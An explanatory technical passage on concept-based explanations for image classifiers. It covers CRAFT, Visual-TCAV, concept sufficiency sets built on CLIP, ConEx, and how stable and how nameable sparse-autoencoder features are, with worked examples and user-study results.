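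Concepts can add information because they draw on many images, whereas a saliency map describes one. In the stripe and brightness example, both models have the same occlusion map for the image with a white left column. Comparing their highest-scoring images among all sixteen black-and-white images of four pixels shows how they differ. The stripe detector's is the white left column on black, with a score of 1, and the brightness meter's is the all-white image, with a score of 2. This comparison fails if every available image has a black right column, because both models then give their highest score to the same image.

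### CRAFT step by step

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that finds concepts without labelled examples. The user picks a class, such as "chain saw", and collects the images that the network assigns to it, including any it misclassifies. The program cuts random crops from these images and enlarges them to the network's input size. An older method, ACE, instead cuts out irregular segments and fills the space around them with a baseline value, which can distort the result. Crops are less likely to cause this problem because many networks are trained on them.

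The program then runs every crop through the first part of the network, $g$, and averages each channel over all positions. Grass at the top of a crop and grass at the bottom therefore count as the same thing. The results form a table $A$ with one row per crop and one column per channel. Non-negative matrix factorisation, or NMF, approximates this table as a product of two smaller ones:

$$A \approx U W^{\top}, \qquad U \ge 0, \; W \ge 0$$

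Each column of $W$ is a concept, and each row of $U$ shows how strongly one crop contains each concept. No entry can be negative, so concepts can only add to one another, which tends to make them resemble parts of objects. Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts per class and illustrated each one with the crops that had the highest coefficients for it. For "chain saw", these crops showed the engine, the blade, a person's head, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks.

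Next, the program gives each concept an importance score, then maps where the concept appears. For a new image, it finds the coefficients that best reproduce the image's activations and traces each coefficient back to the pixels with an attribution method such as Grad-CAM. This produces a separate heatmap for each concept. In one example, a network labelled an astronaut on the moon as a "shovel". An ordinary heatmap didn't explain the error, but CRAFT identified two concepts, "dirt" and "ski pants", which are common in photographs of people shovelling snow.

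When the crops for a concept look like a jumble, CRAFT can take the 10 per cent with the highest coefficients and factorise their activations again at an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged the different properties. Fel and colleagues tested this by asking people to find the odd one out among five crops. Among 37 non-experts, accuracy rose from 61.1 per cent with the original concepts to 67.0 per cent with the finer ones. The increase among 36 machine learning experts, from 70.2 to 74.8 per cent, was not statistically significant.

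Feature visualisation is another way to display a concept. A program adjusts the pixels of a synthetic image until its activations align with the concept as strongly as possible. This can help when the real crops share several properties, because the synthetic image doesn't have to include the coincidences in the photographs. But the program needs extra constraints to keep the image from turning into noise, and these affect what the viewer sees.

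### Importance as attribution

CRAFT calculates importance with the total Sobol index, using concepts in place of image regions. Let $u$ be the coefficients, $M$ a random mask with one value between 0 and 1 for each concept, and $h$ the rest of the network. The masked score is

$$f(M) = h\big((u \odot M)\,W^{\top}\big)$$

and a concept's importance is the share of the variance in this score that involves its mask value.

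CRAFT's importance scores come from an attribution method whose inputs are concepts, so they have many of the same limits as saliency maps. The scores are Sobol indices, which have no sign, so a concept can rank highly because it counts against the class. The baseline is zero, and setting some coefficients to zero may produce activations that no photograph would. A concept absent from an image already has a coefficient of zero, so masking it changes nothing. If a network identifies huskies partly by the absence of snow, the snow concept gets no importance. CRAFT may not even find the snow concept, since it looks for concepts only in images the network has labelled "husky".

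Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, treat all concept importance scores as attribution. They prove that occlusion, RISE, integrated gradients and gradient times input get the best possible scores on deletion, insertion and μFidelity if the concepts come from the second-to-last layer. Concepts from that layer don't interact, because an ordinary classifier computes the class score as a weighted sum of the layer's activations. The proof takes the concepts as given, but even a perfect importance score is of little use if the concept is badly chosen.

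*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach with concepts that the user defines through example images. An earlier method, TCAV, only counted how often moving the activations towards a concept would raise the class score. "Grass" and "dimples" could therefore get the same score for "golf ball", even if dimples mattered far more. Visual-TCAV measures the size of the effect by applying integrated gradients to the feature maps, again with a baseline of zero. It then credits the concept with a share of each channel's attribution, based on how closely that channel is associated with the concept. Two concepts can share channels, so their scores don't add up to the prediction.

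### CRAFT's user test

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT with Colin's procedure, in which a utility above 1 means that the explanations helped people predict the model's answers.

| Explanation during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT, concepts and their maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best saliency map | 1.34 (Grad-CAM) | 1.13 (SmoothGrad, plain gradient) | 1.00 (plain gradient) |

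On huskies and wolves, people who had trained with CRAFT predicted 90.6, 97.3 and 95.5 per cent of the model's answers in the three sessions. Their utility of 1.53 is close to the maximum of about 1.63. Concepts without maps helped people only slightly more than Grad-CAM did, so much of the gain came from combining concepts with maps.

On leaves, CRAFT was only very slightly better than the best saliency maps. On foxes, people with CRAFT correctly predicted 56.5, 50.6 and 49.4 per cent of the model's answers, compared with 58.8, 62.2 and 58.8 per cent for people without explanations.

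The figures for the baseline and the saliency maps are identical to those from the 2021 experiment, so Fel and colleagues evidently compared new participants with earlier ones. The new groups had 22 to 32 people each. (The paper gives a total of 84 for the husky task, but its three groups add up to 76.) Differences between the two sets of participants could easily explain the gap between 1.15 and 1.13 on leaves, but are less likely to explain the husky result.

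The fox result does not fit well with the argument that saliency maps fail because they leave out content. Concept-based explanations helped most on the task where location was already enough, and failed on the task where people seemed to need to know what the network saw. This makes it somewhat more likely that the network's errors on foxes follow no learnable rule.

The display may also be at fault. People shown a set of crops of fox ears still have to guess whether the network responds to the shape, the colour or the fur, as they did with the saliency map.

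### Sufficient sets of concepts

Canizales and colleagues extend sufficient sets from pixels to concepts in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, published in May 2026. They look for a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction no matter which other concepts they erase, and for contrastive sets, which are minimal sets of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction.

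The concepts come from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions that represents both as vectors in the same space. The vector for "harbour" is the average of the CLIP text encoder's outputs for several captions about harbours. Explaining another network requires fitting one linear map from its activations to CLIP's space and another back. The strength of a concept in an image is the cosine of the angle between the concept's vector and the image's, so it can be negative.

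To erase a concept, their own method finds the smallest change that reduces the image's dot product with that concept to zero and leaves its dot products with the other concepts unchanged. This can have side effects. Suppose an image has activations (1, 1), "sea" has the vector (1, 0) and "boat" has the overlapping vector (0.6, 0.8). The dot products are 1 for "sea" and 1.4 for "boat". Erasing "sea" while keeping 1.4 for "boat" gives (0, 1.75). If a classifier used only the second activation, its input would rise from 1 to 1.75, although the only aim was to remove the sea.

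They also tried two existing erasure methods. One, SPLiCE, rebuilds the activations from a few concepts before erasing any. The rebuilding often changed VGG19's prediction even when there was nothing to erase, so the researchers dropped SPLiCE for that network.

With a vocabulary of 300 concepts, checking that a pair is sufficient would mean testing $2^{298}$ combinations of the others. The researchers avoid this by assuming that the classifier head, the part after the activations, is monotonic, meaning that restoring an erased concept never turns the original prediction into a different one. If that holds, they only need to erase all the other concepts together and run the head once.

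They checked the assumption by adding random concepts to sets that had passed this test. The prediction stayed the same 99.1 per cent of the time for lakes that VGG19 had mistaken for pasture, but only 52.5 per cent of the time for rivers that ResNet18 had mistaken for crops. Many of the sets for rivers therefore don't meet the definition of sufficiency. For example, "water" might be enough on its own, but not when "field" is also present.

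Monotonicity isn't needed to show that erasing a contrastive set changes the prediction, because the program has already erased the set and checked. The paper also proves that the one-run test gives the right definition of a minimal contrastive set without monotonicity. But some of the paper's algorithms shrink a set by removing one concept at a time, and without monotonicity they can stop before the set is minimal.

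Canizales and colleagues tested CLIP, ResNet18 and VGG19 on photographs of animals and vehicles and on satellite images. One image could have thousands of explanations, but ten or fewer were usually enough to cover every image in a group, such as correctly classified cars. Explanations with fewer concepts tended to cover more images. For one group of ships, the concept "harbour" alone was sufficient, which suggests that the network relied on the setting.

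Other results are hard to believe. When CLIP correctly classified satellite images of annual crops, two of the most common explanations were "fairy" and "coal". The vocabulary is a more likely cause than a poor linear map, since CLIP needs no map to its own space. If the list has no word for the property the model uses, a word whose vector happens to point in a similar direction can take its place.

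### ConEx

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) starts with named visual attributes, such as "floppy ears" for a golden retriever, which the language model GPT-4o generates for each class. The segmentation model GroundedSAM then searches the photographs for each attribute and outlines any matches. ConEx computes a vector for the attribute by averaging the activations of 100 outlined examples and subtracting the average for 100 segments that show other attributes.

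For a new image, ConEx uses this vector to find where the concept appears and multiplies the result by a saliency map. It also weights each concept by how much the class probability falls when the concept's region is set to zero:

$$w_k = \frac{p_c(x) - p_c(x \text{ without region } k)}{p_c(x)}$$

This weight is the drop in probability from occlusion with a zero baseline, divided by the original probability. If covering a bird's beak lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the weight is 0.3/0.9, or one third. But covering the beak removes its shape as well as its colour. If "yellow beak" and "pointed beak" occupy the same pixels, they get the same weight, and only their vectors can distinguish them. The two vectors will be almost the same if most of the yellow beaks in the examples are also pointed.

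ConEx did slightly better than the best saliency method on ImageNet with a ResNet50 network, scoring 59.1 against 58.0 on insertion and 8.5 against 9.5 on deletion, where lower is better. It also had the best scores on FunnyBirds, a benchmark of artificial birds whose parts can be removed one by one, but Elisha and colleagues gave it the correct list of parts for that test. In a study with 58 people, participants matched a highlighted concept to the right explanation 72.1 per cent of the time, compared with 58.5 per cent for ACE. This shows that they could recognise the concepts, but the study didn't ask them to predict what the network would do.

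A more serious problem is that ConEx keeps a concept only if its outline overlaps enough with the object. Snow around a husky would probably fail this test, even if GPT-4o suggested it. Elisha and colleagues hope that concepts will reduce the influence of background artefacts on explanations, but that is a drawback for an engineer who wants to know whether the network relies on the background.

### Concepts that depend on the extraction method

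The same activations can yield different concepts. Suppose a layer has two channels, a crop has the activations (1, 2), and the class score equals the second activation. NMF could reproduce these activations exactly using the concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1) with coefficients of 1 and 2, or using (1, 1) and (0, 1) with coefficients of 1 and 1. The Sobol indices of the two concepts are 0 and 1 in the first version, but 0.5 and 0.5 in the second. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that CRAFT's factorisation may not be unique, though they saw little variation between runs.

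The concepts also depend on the method used to extract them. *A Holistic Approach* compares NMF with K-means clustering, which ACE uses, and with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. On ResNet50, PCA reproduced the activations best, with an error of 0.54, against 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for K-means. But its concepts changed most when the researchers used different subsets of the images, with an instability score of 0.38, against 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for K-means. PCA can also miss a dog's head if every photograph of a dog contains one, since a constant feature adds no variation.

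Recent work has turned to sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of features. There are usually many more features than channels, but only a few features are active at once. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) describes the motivation for using them. A single channel often responds to several unrelated things, and the hope is that each feature will respond to only one.

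These features can also change from one training run to the next. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows theoretically that different runs are likely to produce different concepts. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) proposed a more stable design, but *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes that stability to how training starts and how the metric works, though its own vision experiment covers only photographs of rabbits. *Beyond SAEs* (October 2026) reported a training method that gives more consistent concepts on both vision and language models.

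Features that change from run to run aren't always noise. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that features which reappear in every run carry most of the information relevant to predictions. The unstable ones matter little individually, but together they often span the same space in each run. For example, two runs might produce differently rotated axes for the same plane. An engineer could then trust the plane but should be wary of assigning a concept to either axis.

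### Names and what they prove

People usually name a concept by looking at the images that activate it most. Fel and colleagues warn that some concepts are hard to label and that this invites confirmation bias. Chiaburu and colleagues tested a more systematic approach. They gave a language model captions of image patches and a feature's activations, and asked it what the feature detects. They then scored the feature by how well a language model could use that description to predict its activations on other images. A user study supported this measure, but the usual measures of a sparse autoencoder's quality did not correlate with it or with one another.

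A good description still shows only that the feature and the property tend to occur together. To go further, *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) gives a vision model a blank white image, artificially activates one feature and has a language model describe the result. This removes the coincidences in real photographs. The description shows how the feature affects the language model's output, but a classifier may use the same feature differently.

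Some features may not represent anything recognisable. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP with ones that had random weights. Some trained features showed clearer concepts at two of the four layers. At the other two, many were ambiguous and not always sharply different from random features.

To check that features matter to a classifier, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* blurred the image regions where selected features were active. This reduced the evidence for the class more than blurring random regions did. But blurring removes every detail in a region, so the test shows where the evidence is without showing which of those details the classifier uses.

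If a feature seems to detect pointed ears, an engineer could test this by rounding the ears in a photograph of a fox and checking the feature's activation and the class score. If only the activation falls, the network detects the shape but doesn't need it for this prediction.
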